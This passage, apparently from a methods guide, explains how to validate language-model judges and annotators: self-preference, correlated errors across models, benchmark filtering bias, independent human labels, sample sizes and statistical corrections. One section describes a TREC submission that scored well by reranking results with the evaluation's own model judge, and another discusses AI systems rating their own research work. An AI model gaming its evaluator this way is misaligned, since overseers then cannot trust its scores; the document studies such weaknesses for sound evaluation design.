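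For news summaries and other tasks with many good outputs, a reference can lead the judge to treat any difference from it as a mistake. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found signs of this in 310 summaries, where judges given a reference flagged more of the correct sentences as mistakes. The increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods, so the evidence that references harm judging is weaker than the evidence that they help.

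A judge can be too strict even when it has the official answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge with the official answers to legal questions agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's responses. On 10.8% of all responses, the judge rejected an answer that people had accepted, and on only 0.9% it accepted one that they had rejected. GPT-4o therefore scored 62.1% according to the judge and 72.0% according to people. Some of the rejected responses were accurate but less specific than the official answer, so this judge could also rank a terse model below a wordier one that is no more accurate.

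Judges sometimes ignore the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with ones that contradicted what the judge had learned in training, and the judges often failed to grade by the new ones. Krumdick and colleagues also saw judges overrule a wrong reference. That is useful when the reference is wrong, but if a tax threshold changed last month, a developer needs the judge to use the new official figure, not the one it learned in training.

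### Mistakes that judge and judged have in common

Researchers call a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers self-preference. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges approved incorrect answers more often when they had written those answers themselves. The difference was especially large when the judge had no reference answer or used its own answer as one. A model that makes a calculation error once is likely to make it again when it checks the result, so self-preference need not involve favoritism.

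The obvious precaution is to use a different model as the judge. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether that is enough. They first needed to measure how much two models' mistakes overlap. Simple agreement doesn't measure this, because two very accurate models agree on most questions just by being right.

Cohen's kappa, applied to whether each model is right or wrong, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the actual figure is 94%, kappa is 0.67, and both models are wrong on 7% of questions instead of 1%.

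The measure that Goel and colleagues developed, CAPA, has the same form but also takes into account which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly. For multiple-choice questions with k options,

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

Here c_obs is the average probability that the two models would pick the same option, and a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option. CAPA is 0 when the models agree only as much as two independent models with the same accuracies would.

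Nine model judges marked 39 models' written answers to difficult questions from many subjects, without reference answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

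A judge that gets a fact wrong will approve the same error in any model's answers, so the result does not require favouritism towards similar models. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) also cites work that links self-preference to how familiar a text is to the judge. That familiarity could lead a judge to favour another developer's model too.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that trend has continued, switching to another leading model as judge gives less protection against shared mistakes than it used to. Faulty answer keys may explain some of the similarity. If a question's official answer is wrong, two perfect models would both be marked wrong, usually for giving the same answer. The similarity scores also come from multiple-choice tests, so they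 may not reflect how similar the models' longer answers are.

### A search engine that ranks with its own judge

A search engine and the judge that evaluates it both predict which documents a person will find useful. Thomas and colleagues point out that evaluation used to have a large advantage, because human assessors had days and a full description of the task, while a search engine had less than a second and a few keywords. That advantage disappears if the search engine and the judge use the same model.

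Clarke and Dietz showed at TREC in 2024 that a system can exploit a model judge by using the judge's own ratings. They knew that the organisers were using UMBRELA, a tool in which a language model rates documents for relevance, so they submitted a system that reordered its results by UMBRELA's ratings. As expected, it scored well.

Suppose a judge labels ten documents relevant, but only seven of them would help the searcher. A system that uses the same judge to rank its results will put those ten first and score 10 out of 10. A rival that returns nine useful documents, of which the judge labels seven relevant, will score 7, so the evaluation will rank it lower even though it returned two more useful documents.

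Thomas and colleagues call a ban on model judges a false solution. A ban would leave it unclear where to draw the line, for example if one medical expert helps to sort the documents and another with the same training assesses them. It would also leave the quality of the human evaluation unexamined. A narrower rule against using the evaluation's own tool would have stopped Clarke and Dietz, but it would not stop a team whose model makes the same mistakes as the judge.

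As one remedy, Thomas and colleagues consider limiting how much computation a system can use, since a search engine that has to answer in a fraction of a second can't run a computationally heavy judge on every document. If systems still reach perfect scores, the researchers recommend improving the evaluation until it is again better than the systems at predicting what searchers want.

### Grammar questions that suit the models

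Using models to decide which questions are sound can distort a benchmark before any grading begins. Tang and Qu (2026) studied this with tests of grammar in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. Each question is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, with one labelled acceptable. A model passes if it gives that sentence the higher probability. Native speakers sometimes reject the label, so benchmark developers usually have people check the pairs.

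Tang and Qu used 348 English sentence pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, each judged by 12. In 19 of the English pairs and 112 of the French, at most half the judges chose the sentence labelled acceptable. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna then checked every pair, either by choosing the better sentence or by rating each sentence separately. The table compares the models with small groups of the human judges on the English pairs, using the remaining judges as the standard.

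| Who checked the pairs | Agreed with the majority of the other judges | Caught labels that those judges rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% |
| Five people, by majority | 93% | 44% |
| A model choosing a sentence | 94–95% | 9–20% |
| Three models choosing, by majority | 95% | 11% |
| A model rating each sentence | 81–90% | 38–52% |

The high agreement in the third and fourth rows means little, because a program that approved every label would agree with the majority on about 95% of the pairs and catch no faulty labels. The percentages in the last column are uncertain because they are based on only 19 rejected labels. On the French pairs, models choosing a sentence did better, catching 38% to 46% of the rejected labels, compared with 50% for one person.

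The models also flagged many pairs whose labels people supported. In one French pair, 92% of the human judges preferred a sentence with "matériaux" to the same sentence with "médiums". All three models rejected that label under both methods, and eight of ten other language models got the pair wrong. Across both languages, those ten models scored on average 18.9 percentage points lower on the supported pairs that Gemini's ratings flagged than on the other supported pairs.

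Deleting every pair Gemini flagged therefore made the test easier, raising the models' average score by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of random pairs made no difference. Filtering the French test by Gemini's ratings removed 426 pairs, but people rejected the labels of only 85 of them. The models scored 3.4 points higher on the remaining pairs than on a version filtered by people.

Tang and Qu tested whether the pairs a checker doubts are simply difficult. The ten models scored 13.7 points lower on supported pairs that a single human judge had flagged. So difficulty explains part of the gap, but the gap was larger for the language models under both methods.

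Tang and Qu fixed their methods in advance and repeated the study in Dutch, where the gap for Gemini's ratings was 13.4 points. The Dutch evidence for a special bias in favour of models is weaker, because the difference from human flags was clear for only one of seven ways of using the models. Scores were also no higher on the test filtered by Gemini's ratings than on the one filtered by people.

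The order of the ten models hardly changed under any filter, so a developer who only wants to know which model has the best grammar might not be misled. A developer who wants to know how close models are to mastering grammar would be. Tang and Qu suspect that the checkers and the tested models learned similar preferences from similar texts, but they did not test this. The tested models had at most 9 billion parameters.

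### Which remedies remove shared errors?

Repeating a judgment removes errors that vary from run to run. Krumdick and colleagues took the majority verdict of five runs for every judgment, but the judges still failed on questions they couldn't answer. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes repeated runs and combinations of prompts as heuristic corrections that don't explicitly model a judge's uncertainty.

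Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, which corrects for a judge's preference for the first one. Repeating the comparison in the same order would preserve that preference. Swapping works because the developer knows how to reverse the cause of the error. She has no similar way to correct a judge that is wrong about leases. Krumdick and colleagues also swapped the order, but that doesn't correct this kind of error.

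Adding judges helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong on 10% of items and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%. But if all three are wrong together on 7% of items and make only their remaining errors independently, the majority vote is wrong on about 7.3%, and adding more judges that share those errors won't bring that below 7%.

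*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, uses three judges from different developers and takes the median score, which limits the influence of one unusually harsh or lenient judge. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different families matched human raters better than one large judge did. But in Tang and Qu's experiment, a panel was no better than its individual members at catching rejected English labels.

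*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) shows that different kinds of judges can make many of the same errors. It compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. One decision model made 84 high-confidence errors, and the median of three language models gave the same wrong answer on 73 of them. The paper counts any disagreement with the reference label as an error, so some of the overlap may come from faulty labels that every competent judge would reject.

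Model judges can also agree closely on an answer that divides human graders. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave one Thai bar exam answer scores of 1, 7 and 8, while Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The answer reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive provision. The examiner who gave it 1 considered that omission nearly fatal, but the models noticed it and still found the reasoning acceptable. This is only one answer, but it shows that a panel of models can make a disputed question look settled.

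When all judges make the same error because the instruction left something out, a more detailed rubric can correct it, as with the answer about the wrong drug. A rubric can't supply knowledge the judges lack, and they may apply the added rules unevenly. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), a study of job advertisements, the prompt told the model to count a single mention of mentoring as evidence of communication skills only if the advertisement elaborated on it or showed other signs of those skills. The model still sometimes applied such detailed rules inconsistently.

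Verified reference answers give a judge knowledge it lacks, at least for questions with one acceptable answer. Developers can also test a judge with answers whose quality they already know. For each exam case, *GPBam* has its judges grade the official solution, the official solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A judge that gives the solution to a different case a high score is probably rewarding legal style, and the test would reveal this even if all three judges did it.

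*The Human Side of ML Engineering* recommends that people review the items a model marks as borderline or inconsistent. This saves effort, but it will miss errors that the judges all make with confidence. Tang and Qu recommend that people check flagged pairs before anyone deletes them, and that developers report how many of the labels rejected by people the model also flags. Measuring this requires people to judge some of the pairs the model approved as well.

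## Which human judgments should the model be checked against?

Suppose a chatbot explains medicines to patients, and a model judge grades the explanations. To check the judge, the developer needs people to grade some of the same explanations, and what she learns depends on whom she asks. A pharmacist can judge whether an explanation is correct, but may no longer notice which words a patient wouldn't know. Patients can say whether they understood it, but may be happy with an explanation that is clear and wrong. She has to follow up with patients to find out whether they then take the right dose.

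| Source of reference labels | Claim it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Ordinary readers take the text this way | Little training, and varying care |
| Trained coders | The model applies the codebook as the project does | They may share conventions that the codebook omits |
| Subject experts | The content is correct by the standards of the field | Scarce, expensive, and sometimes divided |
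| Intended users | The output meets the need it was written for | They may not notice errors |
| Later outcomes | The judgment predicts what happens | Outcomes also depend on things outside the text |

A judge that agrees closely with patients about clarity may still be very bad at spotting a wrong dose, so the developer needs a separate check for each claim she wants to make.

A model can look better or worse depending on whose labels it is checked against, even on the same task. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) studied how TED speakers express feelings, judge people's behaviour and evaluate things in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*. Twenty-four linguistics students labelled the sentences of 22 talks during a one-semester class that included training for the task, and a senior researcher labelled a random sample of 440 sentences. The students did not agree well with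 one another, and the language models agreed best with the senior researcher. A team that had only the students' labels could have concluded that the models were poor at the task. Most of the students were native speakers of German and none of English, which may have made the task harder for them. But only one senior researcher labelled the sample, so we can't tell how often a second specialist would have chosen the same labels.

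Some researchers check a model against existing software instead of human judgments. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of published practice, found 22 papers that compared a model's measurements with a reference standard. Sixteen used labels or survey answers from people. Seven used existing software such as LIWC, which counts words from fixed lists, and five of those mostly did not check whether the software worked for their task. Without that check, a model's agreement with the software does not show that its measurements are accurate.

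Even a human label may reflect less human judgment than it seems to. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) traces how the official answers were set in a benchmark for finding personal information in 24,939 prompts. Two annotators marked each prompt. On some prompts where they differed, there was no third pass, and the official answer repeated the first annotator's. Scoring a model on those prompts compares it with one annotator's judgment, which the other did not share.

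### Comparisons with experts

Expert labels matter most where a wrong answer can look right to non-experts. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks*, Szymanski and colleagues (2024) asked specialists in dietetics and mental health to choose between pairs of chatbot answers, and had a model judge do the same. The specialists agreed with the model's overall preference 68% of the time on dietetics and 64% on mental health, where chance would give 50%. The model judge is now old, and the figures mean little without knowing how often two specialists agree with each other.

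OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) provides that comparison for work tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared finished pieces of work, and OpenAI built an automated grader to predict their preferences. The grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, while the professionals agreed with one another 71% of the time. The grader was therefore nearly as good a guide to a professional's preference as a second professional, although neither would be dependable for any single comparison.

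Grading is easier when experts have already decided what matters. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI had 262 physicians help write criteria for responses to 5,000 health conversations, and GPT-4.1 decided whether a response met each one. OpenAI compared those decisions with physicians' on a set of widely shared criteria. The model's F1 score, averaged over "met" and "not met", was about 0.71, and it scored higher than the average physician in five of seven subject areas. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 could apply the physicians' criteria, but the comparison didn't test whether the model could have written them or would notice a danger they left out.

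Experts often write comments instead of choosing a label, so there is no single right answer for a model to match. In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could judge when two such comments express the same idea. They collected comments by teachers and language models on mathematics lessons and student essays. Experienced educators saw three comments on the same lesson or essay and picked the one whose content differed most, which is easier than rating similarity on a scale. The researchers had GPT-4.1 answer each question five times so they could compare the spread of its choices with the educators'.

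They measured the difference with the Hellinger distance:

H(P, Q) = √[½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²]

Here pᵢ is the share of expert choices that went to comment i, and qᵢ is the model's share. The distance is 0 if the two spreads are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. On the mathematics comments, GPT-4.1 had an average distance of 0.541, compared with 0.650 for a baseline that spreads its choices evenly. On the essay comments, the figures were 0.374 and 0.493. Measures based on shared words or on numerical representations of the text did little better than the baseline on the mathematics comments.

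The judge did well when the experts found the choice easy. GPT-4.1 picked the experts' favourite on 70.6% of the easy mathematics questions but only 44.1% of the difficult ones, where random picks would match a third of the time. Nam and colleagues conclude that the judge can sort comments for people to review but can't replace the review. Its sorting is also limited. When they had it look for the comments that experts most often found different, it missed 13% of them in mathematics and 38% in the essays.

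The shortfall may look larger than it is. An even spread has a distance of exactly 0.650 from a definite answer, so the experts' answers on the mathematics questions seem to have had no spread, most likely because only one expert answered each question. A second expert would also have disagreed with the first sometimes, and so wouldn't have scored 0 either.

### Keeping the human labels independent

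Human labels are good evidence about a model only if neither the model nor the researcher's tuning has influenced them. The texts should also be a random sample of the collection. The model will look worse than it is if people label only texts that were difficult for the model, and better if they label only clear examples. Experts relabelled 10.5% of the same personal information benchmark from scratch, but *Same Output, Different Gold* reports no model scores against their labels because the subset had been selectively processed and would not represent the whole benchmark.

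A simple random sample may contain too few texts from a group of interest. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends dividing the sample by period or data source if the study will compare them. A researcher who labels 100 texts from each of two decades can check the model on both, even if one decade produced ten times as many texts. To estimate accuracy for the whole collection, she has to weight each decade's accuracy by its share of the texts.

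She also needs texts that she didn't use to write the prompt. In the workflow from *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024), people label a sample, and the researcher improves her prompt on one part of it and tests the final prompt on the rest. Suppose she tries 20 prompts on the same 100 texts, and each prompt is really 80% accurate. If their errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 87% on average by luck alone. In practice the prompts will make many of the same errors, so the inflation will be smaller, but she can measure it only with fresh texts.

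The annotators must also work without seeing the model's answer. Researchers who study grammar have long had people correct the output of a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, because this is faster than labelling from scratch. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) found that correcting the parser's output pulled people's labels towards it. Parsers scored better against the corrected labels than against labels people made from scratch, and the experiments suggested that the corrected labels could also be worse.

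Showing reviewers the model's labels can greatly inflate its validation score. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 texts correctly, and a reviewer who sees its labels notices only half of its 20 mistakes. Her labels then match the model's on 90 texts, so the researcher reports 90% accuracy when the true figure is 80%. Having her check more texts would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

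Labels are hard to interpret when the annotators could see a program's suggestions. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues showed experts details that a program had extracted about news events, such as who did what to whom. The experts adopted 60% of the suggestions and finished that part of the work 25% faster. They may have adopted them because they were right, or because accepting a plausible suggestion is easier than looking for a better one. To find out, a researcher could show suggestions for a random half of the texts and check whether the labels differ between the halves.

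Model assistance can also enter a project after people have labelled the data. For *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), professional annotators labelled test questions for cultural sensitivity, with three independent annotations per question in each language. GPT-5.2 also labelled questions, and it later helped review the human labels. The researchers therefore measured the model's agreement with people using the annotators' original submissions, which was possible only because they had kept the labels from before the review.

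The guide, by contrast, accepts as one starting point a reference sample that a strong language model drafts and people then verify. The drafting model should preferably be different from the one under test, so that the tested model isn't scored against its own labels. The two models may still make the same errors, and a reviewer who trusts the draft may leave those errors uncorrected.

Researchers can't always tell whether an annotator used a language model. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked crowd workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated from their text and keystrokes that 33% to 46% had used one. Writing a summary is much more tedious than choosing a label, so the share for labelling may well be lower. But if even a third of workers paste each text into the model being tested, some of the measured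 agreement will be between the model and its own output. Watching annotators work, or hiring people whom the researcher can train and question, protects against this better than collecting another round of crowd labels.

### How many labels are enough?

If a model labels 90 of 100 randomly chosen texts correctly, its accuracy on the whole collection is probably near 90%, but chance could have produced a sample that was slightly too easy or too hard. One standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

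[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share correct in the sample, n is the number of texts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 90 correct out of 100, the interval runs from 83% to 94%. For 360 correct out of 400, it runs from 87% to 93%, so labelling four times as many texts makes the interval about half as wide. The calculation treats the human labels as correct, and labelling more texts does not correct errors in them.

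A hundred labels give a much less precise estimate for a rare category. Suppose five of the hundred comments contain a threat and the model finds four. Its recall, the share of threats it finds, is 80% in the sample, but the 95% interval runs from 38% to 96%, so the model could be missing most threats or almost none. Missed threats barely lower overall accuracy, because so few comments contain one. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of bias in model annotators, recommends measuring the error for each category separately instead of relying on average accuracy.

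To get 100 threats from a simple random sample, the researcher would have to label about 2,000 comments. She can reduce the work by sampling separately from the comments the model flagged and those it did not. Suppose it flagged 500 of 10,000 comments. She labels 100 of the flagged comments and finds 80 threats, which suggests about 400 in the flagged group. She then labels 100 of the other 9,500 and finds 2 threats, which suggests that the model missed about 190. Her estimate of recall is 400 / (400 + 190), or 68%.

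This estimate is weak because it relies on only two missed threats. The 95% interval for 2 out of 100 runs from 0.6% to 7%, so the model may have missed anywhere from about 50 to 665 threats. Even if the figure of 400 is exact, the model's recall could be between 38% and 88%. To narrow that range, she has to label many more of the comments the model passed. Labelling more flagged comments would only improve her estimate of how often a flag is right.

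### When to check again

A validation result applies to one model, one instruction and one population of texts. If any of these changes, the researcher needs a new check, though not always new human labels.

When a developer replaces the model with a newer version, people's labels for the old sample are still valid, because they describe the texts and not the model. The researcher can run the new version on the same texts and compare its labels with theirs. She should also run both versions on the whole collection, which requires no more human labelling. If the versions disagree on 3% of the texts, their accuracies can differ by at most 3 percentage points, because they give the same labels to the rest. She can then have people label a random sample of that 3% to see which version is more accurate.

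The same procedure works if she rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. If she changes a definition, however, the old labels were made under a different one, so people have to relabel at least the texts that the change could affect. And if she uses the same sample to choose among many models and prompts, she gradually tunes to that sample, so she needs fresh texts for the final check.

New texts require new human labels, because the model may not read them as well as the old ones. Gilardi and colleagues would have missed ChatGPT's poor results on the January 2023 tweets about content moderation if they had checked only the older tweets. Even if the model reads both groups of texts equally well, a change in how common a category is can change how often the model is right when it assigns that category. Suppose it finds 90% of threats and wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments. If 20%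 of a forum's comments are threats, 82% of the model's flags are right, but if 2% are threats, only 27% are right.

### When people are the weaker readers

The methods above depend on careful people reading at least as well as the model. They may read less well when, for example, a contract is 300 pages long or a message depends on an allusion the annotator doesn't know. If the model and the annotator disagree about such a text, the annotator's label doesn't show which of them is right.

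*No Big Deal* (Bisbee and Spirling, 2025) treats errors in a model's yes-or-no labels as misclassification, which means recording a true yes as a no or the reverse. This approach does not depend on whether the model or a human reads better, and it does not require the truth to come from a human reader. A researcher needs some cases where she knows the truth, and she may be able to get that from records or by constructing the cases herself.

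In *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, Törnberg (2024) asked GPT-4 and human coders to name a politician's party from a single Twitter message, and checked their answers against public records. GPT-4 was more accurate than the human coders in all 11 countries studied, and was right 93.4% of the time in the United States. It correctly labelled messages that relied on unspoken references or background knowledge. Using the human coders' labels as the reference would have counted some of those correct answers as mistakes.

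A politician's party is a fact about the author, though, and the message may not reveal it. A Republican can write a message that any sensible reader would take for a Democrat's. A model that names the party correctly may have recognised the politician's style, or the message itself, from its training data. The result therefore supports using GPT-4 to infer party membership, but is weaker evidence that GPT-4 reads political positions better than people do. Outcomes often have this limitation. In the speed dates, for example, whether a couple exchanged details also depended on things the transcript left out.

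A researcher who plants cases in a text knows the right labels for them without relying on human judges. Suppose a law firm inserts 50 unfair clauses into ordinary contracts, and a model finds 45 of them while junior lawyers find 30. The firm then has good reason not to treat the lawyers' labels as the truth. But it still doesn't know how the model handles clauses that a real opponent has carefully disguised. It also can't easily count false alarms, because a clause that the model flags in an unaltered contract may be an unfair one that nobody had noticed.

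In other tasks, researchers can replace a question that people answer badly with one they can answer well. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022) did this for SQL, the language used to query databases. Its annotators could not read SQL, so the researchers showed them small example databases and asked which result answered a question written in English. Their answers identified the right program about 75% of the time, which matched the accuracy of the original expert labels. Two of the researchers had measured the experts' accuracy by checking 240 of their labels and correcting 61. To avoid favouring their own view, they kept the original label wherever the question was ambiguous and wrote down a reason for each correction.

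Experts can also use the model's help without losing their independence if they label each text twice. An expert first reads the contract without the model's help and records an answer. She then sees the clause the model relied on and may change her answer, giving a reason. Her first answers show how well people and the model agree, and her second answers are probably closer to the truth. This works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to verify. It will not reveal a clause that both the model and the expert have overlooked.

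Hansen (2026) proposes a validation method for cases where no reliable benchmark exists, and tests it on news articles. A language model reconstructs a passage from its labels, and the researcher checks whether the new passage is consistent in meaning with the original. If the labels lost or distorted the relevant content, the reconstruction should fail. The method includes preliminary tests meant to prevent circular reasoning, and Hansen reports that it identifies cases where models capture economic meaning that human evaluators miss. But a successful reconstruction seems to be better evidence that labels preserve information than that they follow a particular definition. If a model consistently takes "inflation risk" to mean high inflation, it may reconstruct the passage well from the wrong label.

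Anthropic's measure of its own research raises the same difficulty, and here the answer matters a great deal. In September 2026, the company said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and that its own models had made the ratings. People can't easily rate all that work themselves. Human review of code has already become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

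A much smaller human check could still test the figure. Researchers could rate a random sample of their own projects without seeing the model's ratings, and outsiders could rate some of the same projects from the records. If the two groups disagree about what it means to lead a project, the instruction needs a clearer definition before anyone can say whether the model applied it correctly. A rater that overrates projects equally every month would overstate the level, but that alone could hardly produce such a steep rise. Changing the rating model between February and August could produce one, so the same version should rate both months, and people should rate a sample from each.

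## How do labelling errors change conclusions, and can a human sample correct them?

Researchers usually use labels to answer a larger question, such as whether one group complains more than another or whether threats have become more common. Labels that are mostly right can still lead them to the wrong answer.

Suppose she compares messages to a public agency from two regions, and 20% of the messages from each region are really complaints. A model finds 90% of the complaints in both. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other messages from the first region and 15% of those from the second, perhaps because people there write more bluntly. It will report these rates:

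First region: 0.90 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 22%

Second region: 0.90 × 20% + 0.15 × 80% = 30%

The model's errors created the whole eight-point difference, even though 90% of its labels are correct. With 1,000 messages from each region, the difference would be highly significant on a standard test, meaning that chance alone would very rarely produce one so large. Labelling more messages with the same model would only make the researcher more certain of a difference that doesn't exist.

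Statisticians call labelling error differential when the rate of false alarms or missed cases differs between the groups being compared. Equal accuracy in both groups doesn't rule it out. If 20% of the messages in each of two regions are complaints, and the model mislabels 10% of the messages in each, but all its mistakes are false alarms in one region and missed complaints in the other, its labels will give complaint rates of 30% and 10%.

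Errors that occur at the same rates in both groups do a different kind of damage. If the true rates are 20% and 30%, and the model finds 90% of complaints and wrongly flags 10% of other messages everywhere, it will report 26% and 34%. The true difference of ten points has shrunk to eight. In general,

reported difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of negative items that the model leaves unflagged. Errors of this kind can hide a real difference but don't create a false one.

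### Parents' hopes for their children

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) reports differential error in 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. The interviewers asked parents about their hopes for their eldest child, and trained sociologists labelled 789 of the interviews. Their codebook separates ambitions, which are concrete goals such as becoming a doctor, from aspirations, which concern values such as living with dignity. The researchers gave ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2 a definition and four worked examples for each of 19 categories, and asked the models to explain every label.

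ChatGPT matched the sociologists on 91% of decisions, but agreement is inflated because most categories are rare. ChatGPT's average F1 score was only 0.41. It applied most categories too often, some much more than others. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' labels, but about three times as common in ChatGPT's.

Ashwin and colleagues looked for differential error by testing whether characteristics of the interviewee, such as refugee status, education and the sex of the eldest child, predicted the models' mistakes. These characteristics did predict mistakes for many categories. The table shows the effect on the category for low educational ambition.

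| Low educational ambition among… | Sociologists' labels | ChatGPT's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Refugees, compared with hosts | More common (significant) | Less common (not significant) |
| Parents of boys, compared with parents of girls | Less common (not significant) | More common (significant) |

A researcher who relied on ChatGPT would have missed the difference between refugees and hosts, and reported that parents more often had low ambitions for their sons. Ashwin and colleagues published a later version of the study in 2025 that included Llama 3. According to Pita, the best model's errors in that version were related to the interviewees' characteristics in ten of the 19 categories.

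The study doesn't establish the cause. Ashwin and colleagues point out that the training data for language models contains little text by or about people like those interviewed. The refugees' words may also have gone through an extra translation, since some interviews took place in Rohingya and were translated into Bengali, then by machine into English.

As an alternative, Ashwin and colleagues trained a small classifier for each category on the sociologists' labels. Its average F1 score was 0.54, and its errors were related to the interviewees' characteristics in only one category, about as many as chance would produce in 19 tests at the 5% level. They argue that a researcher needs expert labels anyway to find out whether a language model is biased, so she may do better to train a small model on them. But the sociologists had labelled all of the nearly 10,000 question-and-answer pairs in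 789 interviews, and a researcher with 200 labels could hardly train a classifier as good. The classifier would also learn any bias the sociologists had, which this test could not detect.

### Adding the average difference

With only a small human sample, a researcher can still use it to correct the model's overall result. She takes the model's average over the whole collection, then adds the average difference between the human and model labels in the validation sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version of this method, which gives valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about how the model makes its predictions. For an average, the formula is

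θ̂ = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yⱼ − fⱼ)

Here f is the model's label, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and Y is the human label. The first sum covers N items that only the model has labelled, and the second covers the n items in the validation sample. If the model says yes too often, the differences in the second sum will be negative on average and will bring the estimate down. The variance of the estimate is

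Var(θ̂) = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

With human labels alone, the variance would be Var(Y)/n. Because N is usually large, the first term of the corrected variance is small. The correction therefore improves precision when the difference between the human and model labels varies less than the human labels do.

Suppose a model marks 30% of a collection of 10,000 comments as toxic, and people label a random 200 comments from the whole collection. In this sample, the model marks 8 comments as toxic that people label non-toxic, and misses 2 that people label toxic. It is therefore wrong on 5% of the sample and overstates the share of toxic comments by three percentage points. The corrected estimate for the collection is 30% + (2 − 8)/200, or 27%.

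The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth because of sampling, is 1.6 percentage points for the corrected estimate and 3.1 for the 200 human labels alone. The 95% interval runs from about 24% to 30% with the correction and from about 21% to 33% with only the human labels. The researcher would need about 740 human labels to match the corrected estimate's precision without the model. If she had treated the model's labels as correct, she would have reported an interval from 29.1% to 30.9%, which excludes 27%.

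The gain depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose the model is wrong on 20% of the comments, with 13% false positives and 7% false negatives. The corrected estimate is then 24%. Its standard error is 3.2 points, slightly worse than the 3.0 from human labels alone, because correcting the model's mistakes adds about as much uncertainty as its 10,000 labels remove.

The researcher can avoid this loss by taking a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the human-only estimate. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives the weight that minimizes the variance. The corrected estimate gets little weight when the model is poor, so with this weighting the result is never less precise than human labels alone.

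| Standard error, in points | Model wrong on 5% | Model wrong on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Corrected estimate | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Corrected estimate with the best weight | 1.5 | 2.6 |

In practice she has to estimate the weight from her sample, so a very small sample may not give the full benefit.

*Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) compared prediction-powered inference with an earlier correction by Wang and colleagues. Prediction-powered inference kept false positives at the intended rate, but the earlier method did so only under very strong assumptions, such as that the prediction model captured the true relationship exactly.

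The correction also needs a random validation sample, and it doesn't remove mistakes that people and the model share. It can't settle ambiguous texts either, but the researcher can report a range for them.

### Comparing groups and fitting regressions

A correction for the whole collection doesn't necessarily correct a comparison within it. In the example of the two regions, the model's labels give an average of 26%, but the true figure is 20%. Subtracting the six-point error from both regions gives 16% and 24%, so the false difference of eight points remains. To remove it, the researcher has to estimate the correction separately for each region. On average, she will subtract two points in the first and ten in the second, which gives 20% in both.

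She needs more human labels for this. With 200 human labels from each region and many thousands of model labels, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 with human labels alone. She could probably rule out a difference of eight points, but not a difference of five.

Design-based supervised learning, a method by Egami and colleagues, extends the idea to regressions, which estimate how a label is related to several characteristics at once. As Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, describe it, the method combines model and human labels into a corrected value for every text, called a pseudo-outcome. In its simplest form the value is

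Ỹᵢ = fᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − fᵢ)

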